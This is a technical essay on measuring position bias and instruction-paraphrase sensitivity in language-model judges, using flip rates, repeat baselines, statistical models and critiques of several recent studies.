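Shi and colleagues propose a more elaborate score called preference fairness. Write rcn for the number of recency flips and pcn for the number of primacy flips. The formula weights each count by its share of all flips:

raw score = rcn × irr − pcn × ipr

Here irr = rcn / (rcn + pcn) and ipr = pcn / (rcn + pcn). Substituting these shares gives

raw score = (rcn² − pcn²) / (rcn + pcn) = rcn − pcn

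because rcn² − pcn² is the product of (rcn − pcn) and (rcn + pcn). The weights cancel out, and only the difference between the counts remains. (With no flips at all, the shares are undefined, and the sensible value is 0.)

Shi and colleagues then rescale the raw score:

preference fairness = 2 × (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) − 1

They describe the minimum and maximum as the lowest and highest achievable raw scores. With n comparisons, these are −n and n, because every pair could flip in the same direction. The final result is therefore (rcn − pcn) / n, which is the positional preference score above.

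This step assumes that "achievable" refers to the theoretical extremes rather than the extremes observed in the data. Shi and colleagues explain that a score of 1 requires zero consistency and a recency flip on every pair, which supports this reading. Their results for 22 judges on two benchmarks also fit it, since the absolute value of the fairness score is at most one minus the consistency in all 44 cases. For Llama-4-Scout on DevBench, the absolute fairness score and one minus the consistency are both 0.88.

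Ties complicate the equivalence. The two shares in the formula must add up to 1, so every inconsistent pair has to count as either primacy or recency. If a judge picks the first option in one order and declares a tie in the other, counting the pair as a full primacy flip gives it the same weight as a pair where the judge picked the first option both times. Giving pairs with one tie half weight would make the score equal to the share of verdicts for the last option minus the share for the first.

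The simplification undermines one of the arguments for the formula. It shows that preference fairness is exactly the difference between the two counts, each divided by n. Shi and colleagues object to dividing the counts by n because, they argue, the result depends on the size of the data set. That objection was already weak, because a larger data set makes the fractions more precise without moving them in any particular direction.

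They also object, rightly, that some studies report primacy and recency as shares of the flips alone, which makes a judge with one flip in a hundred look as biased as one that flips every time. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results for three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Of the flips with a clear direction, 64% favored the last position for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% for GPT-4o-mini, and 99.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By this measure, DeepSeek's preference for the last position looks about two thirds as large as Haiku's.

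In raw counts, however, DeepSeek's lean toward recency is small. It had 68 recency flips and 38 primacy flips, a difference of 30, while Haiku had 794 and 1, a difference of 793. If both judged the same pairs, Haiku's positional preference score was about 26 times as large. The statistical model in *BayesJudge* also treats DeepSeek's position effect as negligible. The lean is probably real, though, because a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as DeepSeek's only about once in 200 attempts.

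Shi and colleagues observe that judges generally become fairer as they become more consistent, and they take this as support for their measure. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because a judge with a consistency of 0.9 can't have a preference score beyond ±0.1, while one with a consistency of 0.5 can have any score between −0.5 and 0.5. A similar caution applies to *DIAL*, where the fitted position effects broadly track the judges' flip rates. A judge with a strong lean must flip often, but a judge can also flip often with its flips split evenly between the two positions.

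### The same judge can lean differently on another benchmark

In their main study, Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models on 22 kinds of task. They compared each candidate's answers with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench and with human-written solutions on DevBench. An appendix adds seven open-weight judges. All of these judges are now old, but the contrasts between the benchmarks are still useful.

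| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench score | DevBench consistency | DevBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet was only slightly less consistent on DevBench than on MT-Bench, so reporting consistency alone would miss that its flips became much more one-sided. On MT-Bench, 18% of its verdicts flipped, almost equally in both directions. On DevBench, 24% flipped, and a positional preference score of 0.22 means that about 23 of those 24 percentage points favored the last option.

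Llama-4-Scout looks like an ordinary judge on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it chose the last option in both orders for 88% of pairs, so most of its verdicts contained no information about which solution was better. Qwen2.5-7B favored the first option, about half as strongly.

Shi and colleagues used regressions to find what predicts the fairness score. Dropping the judge's identity raised the unexplained variation by 32%, while dropping the task raised it by 6%. The judge's identity therefore matters most, but the table shows that no judge has the same score in every setting.

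That helps explain why descriptions of the same model conflict. Gu and colleagues write that GPT-4 tends to favor the first position and ChatGPT the second. But in Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT ran on at the time, favored the first answer on 40 pairs and the second on only one. Shi and colleagues call GPT-3.5-Turbo recency-preferring on MT-Bench and primacy-preferring on DevBench, but its scores of 0.06 and −0.02 were too close to zero to show a clear lean on either.

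*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges given the same prompts also favor different positions when they choose among more than two. The judges picked a rating from a five-point scale whose entries appeared in ten balanced orders, so a judge with no positional preference would pick each position 20% of the time. The study measures the departure from 20% with a chi-square statistic, which also grows with the number of verdicts, so it is a poor basis for comparing judges across data sets of different sizes.

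The same experiment compared ten balanced orders with ten repeats in the usual order. Balancing removed the average lean by construction, but it detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the judges with the strongest lean. It never made agreement detectably worse.

### High repeatability alongside a strong position bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They ran all judges at temperature 0 and, where they could, turned off or restricted reasoning in models that have it built in.

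They measured position bias for all 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. For 17 of the judges, they also ran each comparison three to five times, in both orders, with caching disabled. They measured repeatability, which they called test-retest reliability, with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Order flip rate | Reported position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
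| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 0.013 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the largest position bias. When the answers stayed in the same order, its runs matched the majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so two runs disagreed on at most about 1% of comparisons. Swapping the order changed 18.9% of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox.

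"Paradox" is a strong word, since labeler D also combines perfect repeatability with a lean towards one position. Norman and colleagues also describe repeatability and position bias as mathematically orthogonal, meaning that neither constrains the other. That is nearly right for moderate biases but fails at the extreme, because a judge with a score of 1 or −1 has to choose the same position every time and is therefore perfectly repeatable. Llama-4-Scout came close to this extreme on DevBench, with a score of 0.88 and a repetition stability of 0.98.

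High repeatability does not imply position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were highly repeatable, and each changed fewer than 4% of its verdicts when the options were swapped.

The scale of the reported bias figures is inconsistent with their definition. Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(first) − 0.5|, which cannot exceed half the order flip rate in a two-option comparison. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit is 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192. The reported values for nine of the 17 judges exceed their limits.

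The figures are most likely the absolute value of the full positional preference score, which is twice the stated quantity. Qwen's 0.192 would then almost equal its flip rate of 0.189, as it should if nearly all its flips went the same way. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also nearly match their flip rates. The small excess may be because the bias figures and the flip rates come from separate runs.

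Ties are another possible explanation, since MT-Bench allows them. If a judge with no positional preference declares a tie on 20% of comparisons, the first option wins only 40% of comparisons. If the stated formula counts ties in the total, it would then give a bias of 0.10. Ties would not explain why several of the figures are so close to the flip rates.

The scale matters because Norman and colleagues treat a bias above 0.10 as severe. On the stated scale, a judge without ties would need an order flip rate of at least 20% to reach that threshold, and none of the 17 judges had a rate that high on MT-Bench. The central observation still holds because it depends only on Qwen's flip rate and repeatability. The absolute value also does not show whether Qwen favored the first answer or the last.

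At the other end of the range, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reported bias of 0.002. Norman and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was about 70 times as large, but this ratio means little because 0.002 is indistinguishable from zero. With 2,391 comparisons and a typical flip rate of 10%, an unbiased judge's positional preference score would average about 0.005 in absolute value by chance alone. Chance scores are larger in small data sets. Even if unbiased, Labeler N, tested on only 80 pairs, would show a score of about 0.06 in one direction or the other.

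Norman and colleagues' results only loosely support their further conclusion that reasoning models and frontier models have systematically lower position bias than small, cheap ones. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with only 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers had predicted values below 0.05 for three models built for reasoning, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction. Because they suppressed the reasoning, we can infer little from these results about how such models judge when they can use it.

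The same model can also have very different flip rates in different studies. Llama-3.3-70B changed 7.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts in Norman and colleagues' experiment and 20% in Shi and colleagues'. Shi and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, used different pairs of answers, and may have treated ties differently. The model's positional preference was similar in both studies, at 0.057 and 0.05, if the bias figures are full positional preference scores.

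### Opposite leanings cancel out

A positional preference score near zero can have two very different explanations. Consider a fourth imaginary labeler, M (for mixed), which always gives the same answer when the identical comparison is repeated. On 21% of pairs it picks whichever option is first, on another 21% it picks whichever is last, and on the remaining 58% it picks the same option in both orders. The order determines M's verdict on 42% of pairs, so its consistency is 0.58. But its positional preference score is 0 because its primacy and recency flips are equally common. Both values are the same as N's.

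MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B (18.1% compared with 18.9%), but its reported bias was only about a tenth as large. Some of its flips must be chance, since two of its runs in the same order disagreed on up to 11% of comparisons. The rest could come from a preference for the first option on some pairs and the second on others.

Splitting the comparisons by task can expose such leanings if they vary by task, as Claude-3.5-Sonnet's did. A more general method is to average the size of the difference on each pair, ignoring its sign, so that opposite leanings cannot cancel. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) does this by measuring the mean absolute error and the mean squared error between a judge's judgments in the two orders.

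If the judgments are choice probabilities, the mean absolute error is the average of |p1 − p2|. It is 0 for N, 0.30 for F and 0.42 for both D and M. The mean squared error is 0.09 for F but remains 0.42 for D and M, because squaring shrinks moderate differences and leaves complete reversals unchanged. One error can therefore rise while the other falls. In that study, having judges answer without writing out their reasoning always reduced the squared error, even when it increased the absolute error, which suggests fewer extreme reversals.

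This remedy only works with graded judgments. With one verdict per order, coded as 0 or 1, both errors equal the order flip rate, and N's error goes back up to 0.42. Reading probabilities from a judge's first token is risky, since Villuri and colleagues found that these can differ from the verdict the judge finally gives. Repeating each order avoids that problem and distinguishes N from M, because two runs in the same order disagree on 42% of N's comparisons and on none of M's.

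## Separating random variation from frame dependence

Labelers N, F and D all have an order flip rate of 42%, but they differ in their repeat baseline, which is how often a labeler's choice changes when the same comparison is repeated in the same frame. Subtracting this baseline from the flip rate removes the contribution of chance, provided the baseline is measured in both frames.

### Subtracting the repeat baseline

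Take a single comparison in two frames, and suppose the verdicts are independent draws. Two verdicts from different frames disagree with probability

p1 × (1 − p2) + (1 − p1) × p2 = p1 + p2 − 2 × p1 × p2

Two verdicts from the first frame disagree with probability 2p1(1 − p1), and two from the second with probability 2p2(1 − p2). The average of these is

p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − p1² − p2²

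Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the excess disagreement:

excess = p1² + p2² − 2 × p1 × p2 = (p1 − p2)²

The true excess cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the two choice probabilities are equal. The values for the three labelers are as follows.

| Labeler | Disagreement between orders | Within, x first | Within, x second | Average within | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
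| N | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| F | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Labeler N would disagree with itself just as often if the options stayed in the same order. Labeler F would still disagree with itself on 33% of comparisons, so swapping the options adds only nine percentage points to its flip rate. Labeler D never disagrees with itself when the order is fixed, so the swap accounts for its entire 42% flip rate.

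Over many comparisons, the excess is the average of (p1 − p2)². An excess of 0.09 could therefore come from a shift of 0.3 on every pair, as with F, or from a complete reversal on 9% of pairs and no shift on the others.

If the labeler can also declare a tie, two verdicts agree when both are x, both are y or both are ties. The same subtraction then gives half the sum, over the three outcomes, of the squared differences between the two frames' probabilities. Suppose a labeler's probabilities for x, tie and y are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one frame and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. The excess is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.04.

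Subtracting the repeat flip rate also strengthens the claim by Shi and colleagues that position bias is not random, at least for their strongest judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B changed 18% to 20% of their verdicts after a swap, compared with a repeat flip rate of at most about 10%. If the repeats covered both orders, the excess is at least eight percentage points, and chance cannot explain it. A judge with a stability of 0.85, however, could reach a flip rate of 20% by chance.

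A single earlier verdict does not provide a repeat baseline. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), judges label each passage as neutral or as biased in one of two directions, once on clean text and once on a noisy version with the same meaning. The flip rate is the share of passages whose two labels differ. Comparing each judge with its own clean verdict removes standing differences of opinion between judges. The paper argues that it also factors out the judge's inconsistency, but the clean verdict is itself one random draw. Labeler N would score 42% on this measure even if the noise had no effect on its labels.

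The same paper more helpfully distinguishes between flips from neutral to biased and flips from biased to neutral. As with primacy and recency flips, clearly more flips in one direction would be evidence of a real effect even without repeats.

The identity holds only if the verdicts are independent. Cached repeats make the baseline too low and the excess too high, as do people who remember their earlier choices.

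### A shift of 0.1 adds one point of flips

The excess flip rate is the square of the shift in choice probability, so moderate shifts barely affect it. Suppose a labeler picks x with probability 0.75 when x is first and 0.65 when x is second. Its order flip rate is 42.5% and its repeat baseline is 41.5%, a difference of only one percentage point. But if x were always the same model's answer, that model would win 75% of its comparisons in one order and 65% in the other, and many benchmark rankings depend on much smaller gaps.

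Shifts of 0.3 and 0.5 add 9 and 25 points. The square root of the excess is easier to read because it is on the same scale as a choice probability. It is 0.1 for this labeler, 0.3 for F and about 0.65 for D.

When the shift is in the same direction on most pairs, it is far easier to detect with the positional preference score than with the flip rate. With 1,000 pairs and one verdict per order, the typical chance error in this labeler's flip rate is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the one-point difference to be detected. Its positional preference score would be about −0.10, with a typical chance error of 0.02.

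### Repeating only one frame can give the wrong sign

A researcher with a limited budget might repeat only the original order and use that as the baseline. The subtraction then gives

disagreement between frames − disagreement within frame 1 = (p2 − p1) × (1 − 2p1)

For F, repeating only the order with x first gives 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, nearly three times the true excess. Repeating only the order with x second gives 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06, as if F were steadier when the order changes than when it stays the same. The result is negative whenever the choice probability in the unrepeated frame is on the same side of 0.5 as in the repeated frame, but further from it. If the probability in the repeated frame is 0.5, the result is zero whatever the probability in the other frame.

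Language-model judges are often more consistent in one order than in the other. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three unnamed language models judge pairs from five data sets, 12 times in each order, at a temperature of 0.1. On 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and the data, the model gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one order. Its verdicts in the other order were often mixed. They hypothesize that a judge is stable when the option it prefers is in the position it favors, and wavers when the two preferences conflict.

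Suppose a judge always picks x when x is first and picks it 80% of the time when x is second. The true excess flip rate is 0.04, but repeating only the stable order would give an estimate of 0.20, and repeating only the unstable order would give −0.12.

The same data show that chance cannot be the whole explanation. For one model on one data set, all 24 verdicts agreed on 37.1% of pairs, and verdicts were split in both orders on 6.3%. If order had no effect and the 12 verdicts in one order all matched with probability r, both orders would be unanimous with probability r² and both would be split with probability (1 − r)². An r of 0.61 reproduces the 37.1% but predicts splits in both orders on 15% of pairs. Letting r vary from pair to pair raises that 15%, so the observed 6.3% is too low for a judge unaffected by order.

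Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, measured how much responses vary across repeated runs and across paraphrases, but they repeated only one wording. They gave language models a mathematics problem with five candidate answers and asked which were correct. They ran one instruction five times and divided the number of distinct responses by five to get a randomness score. They ran each of five paraphrases once and calculated a paraphrase score the same way. Chance contributes to both scores, so the paraphrase score alone does not measure the effect of wording. The difference between the two scores is more informative, but only if responses to the other four paraphrases vary randomly about as much as responses to the one they repeated.

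Low scores in that study can also be misleading. GPT-4 appeared less consistent than most of the open models because, according to Ahn and Yin, the open models often returned invalid or empty answers, which match one another.

The measure in the paper's title compares the answers that a model lists as correct with those left over when it lists the incorrect ones. A score of 0 means that the two sets match. On a set of problems about equations in scientific papers, GPT-4 averaged 42.8 over five runs of the original wording, with a standard deviation of 0.7. With a paraphrase that asked for the "appropriate" answers, it scored 48.3, far outside its run-to-run variation. (Whether "appropriate" asks the same question as "correct" is debatable.)

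The results for Mixtral, an open model, are harder to interpret. On a set of multiple-choice problems, it scored 63.6 with the original wording in the paraphrase experiment, but averaged 67.1 (standard deviation 0.6) with the same wording in the repeat experiment. Something besides run-to-run variation seems to have changed between the two experiments. Mixtral's score of 73.3 on one paraphrase may therefore reflect that change as well as the wording.

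### Noise can hide a real effect

Random errors add flips, but they also pull choice probabilities towards 0.5, which shrinks the excess. Suppose an error reverses each of D's verdicts with probability 0.2. On the pairs where D follows position, its choice probabilities move from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2. D's order flip rate rises from 42% to 47%, but its repeat baseline rises from 0 to 32%, so the excess falls from 42 points to 15.

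If errors reverse a verdict with probability q, a choice probability p becomes q + (1 − 2q) × p. The gap between two frames is multiplied by 1 − 2q, and the excess by (1 − 2q)². Two judges with the same underlying position preferences could therefore have different excesses only because one makes more random errors.

Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, tried to reverse this shrinkage. They called the random errors flipping noise, and the first version of *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* claimed to be the first study to measure such noise and reduce its effect on bias metrics. Their model supposes that a judge has an original decision on each comparison, which noise reverses with probability q. Solving the formula above for p gives

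corrected probability = (observed probability − q) / (1 − 2q)

Wei and colleagues correct a judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the human label, for random error. They do this separately for comparisons that show the human-preferred response first and those that show it second, and call the difference between the two corrected accuracies position bias. Psychologists' true-and-error model of human choices also separates an underlying preference from random error.

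The study covered 54 judges, each a combination of one of three OpenAI models with a prompt template from earlier research. To estimate q, each judge repeated 200 comparisons five times in each order. In a separate test of GPT-4o, self-consistency (1 − q) ranged from 0.967 to 0.977 at temperature 0 and from 0.914 to 0.946 at temperature 0.7. It was always slightly lower when the human-preferred response came second, which is another reason to repeat both orders. At these noise levels the correction is small. With q = 0.03 in both orders, a measured bias of 0.10 becomes about 0.106.

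For noisier judges, the correction depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose F's original decision is the option it picks most often, which is x in both orders, and the human labelers also prefer x on every pair. F then departs from its original decision 10% of the time when x is first and 40% when x is second. The corrected accuracy is 1 in both orders, so the position bias is 0. Reversing the order changes F's probability of choosing x by 0.3, but the correction counts the entire change as noise.

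Now suppose the human labelers prefer x on only half of the pairs. The average q is 0.25 in both orders, and the observed accuracy is 0.65 with the human-preferred response first and 0.35 with it second. The corrected values are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a position bias of 0.6, twice the actual shift. The formula fails here because it assumes the same q for all comparisons in an order, while F's error rate varies from pair to pair. Real judges also violate this assumption, since Yagubyan found that most of the instability came from a few questions.

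Uncorrected choice probabilities seem the better target for training data and rankings, because developers use the verdicts a judge actually gives, noise included.

### Shuffling the frame labels

An excess estimated from a limited number of verdicts will rarely be exactly zero, even for a labeler that ignores the frame. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce an excess at least as large as the observed one. It relies on the fact that if the frame has no effect, the verdicts on a comparison are interchangeable across frames.

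1. Collect at least two verdicts on each comparison in each frame.
2. Calculate the excess for each comparison and average it over all comparisons.
3. Within each comparison, shuffle the frame labels among the verdicts and recalculate the average.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as large as the original.

The labels must stay within their own comparison, because different pairs have different choice probabilities.

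With exactly two verdicts per order, the test reduces to a count. Only comparisons with two verdicts for x and two for y matter, because every other combination gives an excess of zero whichever order each verdict came from. Two verdicts for each option can be arranged in six ways, and in two of them both verdicts for x come from one order and both verdicts for y from the other. If the order has no effect, this complete separation should occur in a third of these comparisons. The expected share is one third for N, 61% for F and 100% for D.

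A single comparison usually provides too little evidence. Suppose F judges a pair ten times in each order and picks x nine times when x is first and six times when x is second. These counts exactly match F's expected counts, yet shuffling the labels produces a gap at least this large 30% of the time. Combining many comparisons makes the test powerful.

The verdicts must also be interchangeable in every respect except the frame. If a researcher runs one order on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the effect of the update will show up in the test as an effect of order. Randomly interleaving runs of the two orders avoids this.

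### Models with an order term

Statistical models can estimate how strongly a judge leans towards a position while allowing some pairs to be more lopsided than others. *BayesJudge* gives each pair a strength of preference θ and each judge a position term β. The log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the probability that x wins divided by the probability that y wins) are then

log-odds with x first = 2θ + 2β

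log-odds with x second = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. For F the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so θ is about 0.65 and β about 0.45. A positive β means a lean towards the first option. With only one order, the data determine θ + β but neither term separately. *BayesJudge* also has a parameter for ties, which drops out of these log-odds because they compare only x with y.

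*BayesJudge* estimated β for three judges of machine-written summaries. Each judge compared every pair once in each order at temperature 0. The last column, calculated from β, gives the chance that the first option wins on an evenly matched pair, excluding ties.

| Judge | β | First option wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% |

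The plausible range for DeepSeek includes zero. β acts on the log-odds, so the same value moves a choice probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.99.

On 1,000 artificial comparisons, the method estimated a β of 0.01 for a judge built to have no position bias and 1.40 for one built to favor the first option. Estimates from a single order remained clearly wrong. Including β raised the average probability that the model assigned to new artificial data by a factor of 1.7, but only by about 1.14 on the real summaries. The artificial judges followed the model's assumption that each judge has the same β on every pair, so this test could not show what happens when that assumption fails.

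It probably does fail for many judges. Vardasbi and colleagues classified one model as favoring the first option on 30.3% of pairs in one data set and the last option on 32.6%. Chance may have put some of those pairs in the wrong group, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, because the model's choices were stable in at least one order on nearly all pairs. Fitting a single β to this judge would give an estimate near zero, as it would for labeler M.

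DeepSeek completely reversed its verdict on 106 pairs when the order of the summaries changed. *BayesJudge* has only one verdict per order, so it cannot show whether those reversals were chance or order effects that differ from pair to pair. The small β shows only that DeepSeek's average lean toward one position was slight. These limits weaken the paper's conclusion that the quality of the summaries mainly drove DeepSeek's verdicts.

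### Variance components

A natural extension is to let the effect of the order differ between pairs. The excess then splits into two parts:

average of (p1 − p2)² = (average of p1 − p2)² + variance of (p1 − p2) between pairs

The first term comes from the labeler's overall lean toward one position and equals the square of the positional preference score. The second term comes from order effects that vary from pair to pair. These two terms and the repeat baseline are together enough to distinguish all four imaginary labelers.

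| Labeler | Repeat baseline | Overall lean, squared | Variation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Each row adds up to the same order flip rate of 0.42.

The split also helps interpret the results for two judges in the study by Norman and colleagues. For MiniMax M2.7, the excess is at least seven points (18.1% minus at most 11%), but the overall lean contributes only 0.04 points (0.020 squared). Nearly all of its order dependence must therefore come from opposite leanings on different pairs, which cancel out. For Qwen 3 8B, the excess is about 18 points, and the overall lean accounts for just under four of them. A judge that follows the first position on about a fifth of pairs and ignores position on the rest would produce much the same figures.

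A common way of estimating these components gives results that are too high. It takes the share of verdicts for x in each order and squares the difference. With n verdicts per order, chance adds p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n to the expected result. For N, whose true excess is zero, that is 0.042 with ten verdicts per order and 0.42, the same as N's flip rate, with one.

Counting disagreements between pairs of verdicts avoids this problem, but it can give a negative estimate for an individual comparison. For example, if a labeler picks x once and y once in each order, the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Analysts should keep negative values when averaging over comparisons, because replacing them with zero would create an excess where none exists.

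### Reading choice probabilities from tokens

Some judges' choice probabilities are available without repeated calls. If a judge must answer with a single token, one call in each order gives the probability of each answer. For F, two calls would give 0.9 and 0.6 directly, and the excess could be calculated from them.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* provides evidence that token probabilities are useful. It tested four judges on two sets of answers with human preference labels, and compared taking the most probable judgment with averaging all the available judgments, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average matched the human labels more often in 92 of 120 cases. The most probable judgment was often a tie, which discards slight preferences.

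When a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the probability of the verdict token may differ from the judge's choice probability. Suppose a judge's reasoning favors x in 70% of runs and its verdict always follows its reasoning. Its choice probability is 0.7, but once it has written its reasoning, the probability of the token for x is either 1 or 0. An analyst who used that token probability would get a repeat baseline of zero and mistake a judge like N for a deterministic one.

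Real judges show a similar narrowing. The judgment-distribution study put the possible judgments on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of each judge's probability distribution over them. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation was 0.114 without written reasoning and 0.012 with it. A second piece of reasoning could still reach a different verdict.

Having the judge answer without reasoning avoids the problem but changes how the judge behaves. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.3% to 85.9%, while that of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Measuring Prometheus without reasoning would reveal little about how it behaves when it reasons.

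The order flip rate also depends on the sampling temperature. The probabilities in the study describe a judge that samples at temperature 1. At temperature 0, F would choose x in both orders, apart from occasional rounding effects, so its order flip rate would drop from 42% to nearly zero.

Vardasbi and colleagues took a more indirect approach by asking the judge how confident it was. On a tenth of the pairs, they fitted a formula that predicts the vote margin between the two options from the judge's stated confidence. They used the prediction to decide when further repeats were pointless. This required 87% fewer calls than making 24 per pair, with a slight loss of accuracy. However, deciding when to stop requires only a rough estimate of the margin, whereas estimating p1 − p2 requires a separate choice probability for each order.

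### When one run per frame is enough

One verdict per order is enough to detect an overall lean towards a position if there are many pairs, because chance flips cancel out on average. For this purpose, more pairs are usually a better use of the budget than repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

One verdict per order is also enough when the order flip rate is clearly above 50% and ties are impossible, because chance alone cannot produce such a rate. With a lower flip rate, one verdict is enough if earlier repeats have shown that the baseline repeat flip rate is close to zero. Those repeats need to use similar pairs and the same model version, instruction and settings, because Claude Haiku 4.5's repeat flip rate changed about twentyfold between two of Ayyagari's experiments.

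Choosing a winner takes fewer verdicts than measuring frame dependence. Vardasbi and colleagues ask for one verdict in each order and stop if the two verdicts agree. If not, they continue in both orders until one option is ahead, up to a limit of 24 calls. Depending on the model and the task, this averaged 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair and matched the accuracy of using all 24. It works because at least one order almost always gives a stable verdict, so if the two orders agree, they must agree on that verdict. But the procedure collects more verdicts on the pairs that flip, so pooling all the verdicts would overstate the flip rate.

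One verdict per frame is not enough to show how much of a moderate flip rate comes from the frame, or which pairs depend on it. It also can't distinguish N from M, since both have the same flip rate and no overall lean. This problem is more common with paraphrases than with swaps, because rewording doesn't move either response into a first or last position that the labeler might favor. A new wording may help x on one pair and y on the next, so there may be no overall lean to measure, only a flip rate.

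Measuring the excess directly takes at least two verdicts in each frame, or four per comparison. A researcher who cannot collect four verdicts for every comparison can collect the extra ones on a random sample. Choosing only the comparisons that flipped the first time would select the noisiest ones and make the repeat baseline too high.

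## Rewording the instruction: paraphrase flip rates

The paraphrase flip rate is the share of comparisons on which a labeler's verdict changes when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. It is harder to measure than the order flip rate, because rewording the instruction may change its meaning. An instruction can also be reworded in countless ways, while two options have only two orders, so any paraphrase flip rate applies only to the wordings tested.

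### When two instructions ask the same question

Two instructions are equivalent if they offer the same set of answers, give each answer the same meaning, and name the same criterion. For example, in one pair from JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one instruction asks which response "is better" and the other tells the judge to "choose the better response", and both call for A or B. If only one instruction added "or declare a tie", they would no longer be equivalent, because a judge that declared a tie could not give the same verdict under the other.

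Two instructions are not valid paraphrases if one inverts the question. Suppose one asks whether a statement is factually correct and the other asks whether it contains factual errors. A judge that considers the statement accurate will answer yes to the first and no to the second, and a researcher who compares the raw answers will record a flip. If one of five instructions is inverted and the researcher weights all ten pairings equally, four pairings include the inverted one, so every perfect judge would appear to flip 40% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues blamed the inverted instruction in their withdrawn first version because the flip rates were nearly the same for every judge.

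Translating "no errors" back into "correct" before comparing the answers removes the spurious flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues still exclude inverted questions because they consider handling a negation a separate test of comprehension. Without inverted questions, the comparison can't detect a judge that always answers yes, since that judge agrees with itself perfectly across any two wordings of the same polarity. Inverting the question and translating the answer would expose it, much as swapping the options exposes a preference for one position. Bellibatlu and colleagues check for this separately, and none of their judges came close to giving the same answer every time. Other researchers have studied positive and negative wording directly. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, a January 2026 paper, is about framing bias in language-model judges.

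The hardest condition to verify is that both wordings use the same criterion. The JudgeSense instructions for comparing responses use "better", "of higher quality" and "stronger", which are close to synonyms, but nobody independently rated the benchmark's 40 instruction pairs for equivalence. Language models checked the pairs and were unanimous, but they had consulted the program that generated the pairs, and Bellibatlu and colleagues give that check no weight. Two wordings can also share a criterion but set different standards. For example, a judge might require more of an "accurate" statement than of a "factually correct" one. Choosing between two responses is less prone to this problem because it needs no cut-off.

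### JudgeSense: 880 items, two wordings each

The current version of JudgeSense has four tasks, only two of which are comparisons. In the preference task, the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses, and in the relevance task it picks the passage more relevant to a medical query. In the factuality task, it decides whether a statement is correct, and in the coherence task it rates a text from 1 to 5. Each task has five instructions, and each item appears with two of them. The 25 judges come from eight developers, not including OpenAI, and all but one ran at temperature 0.

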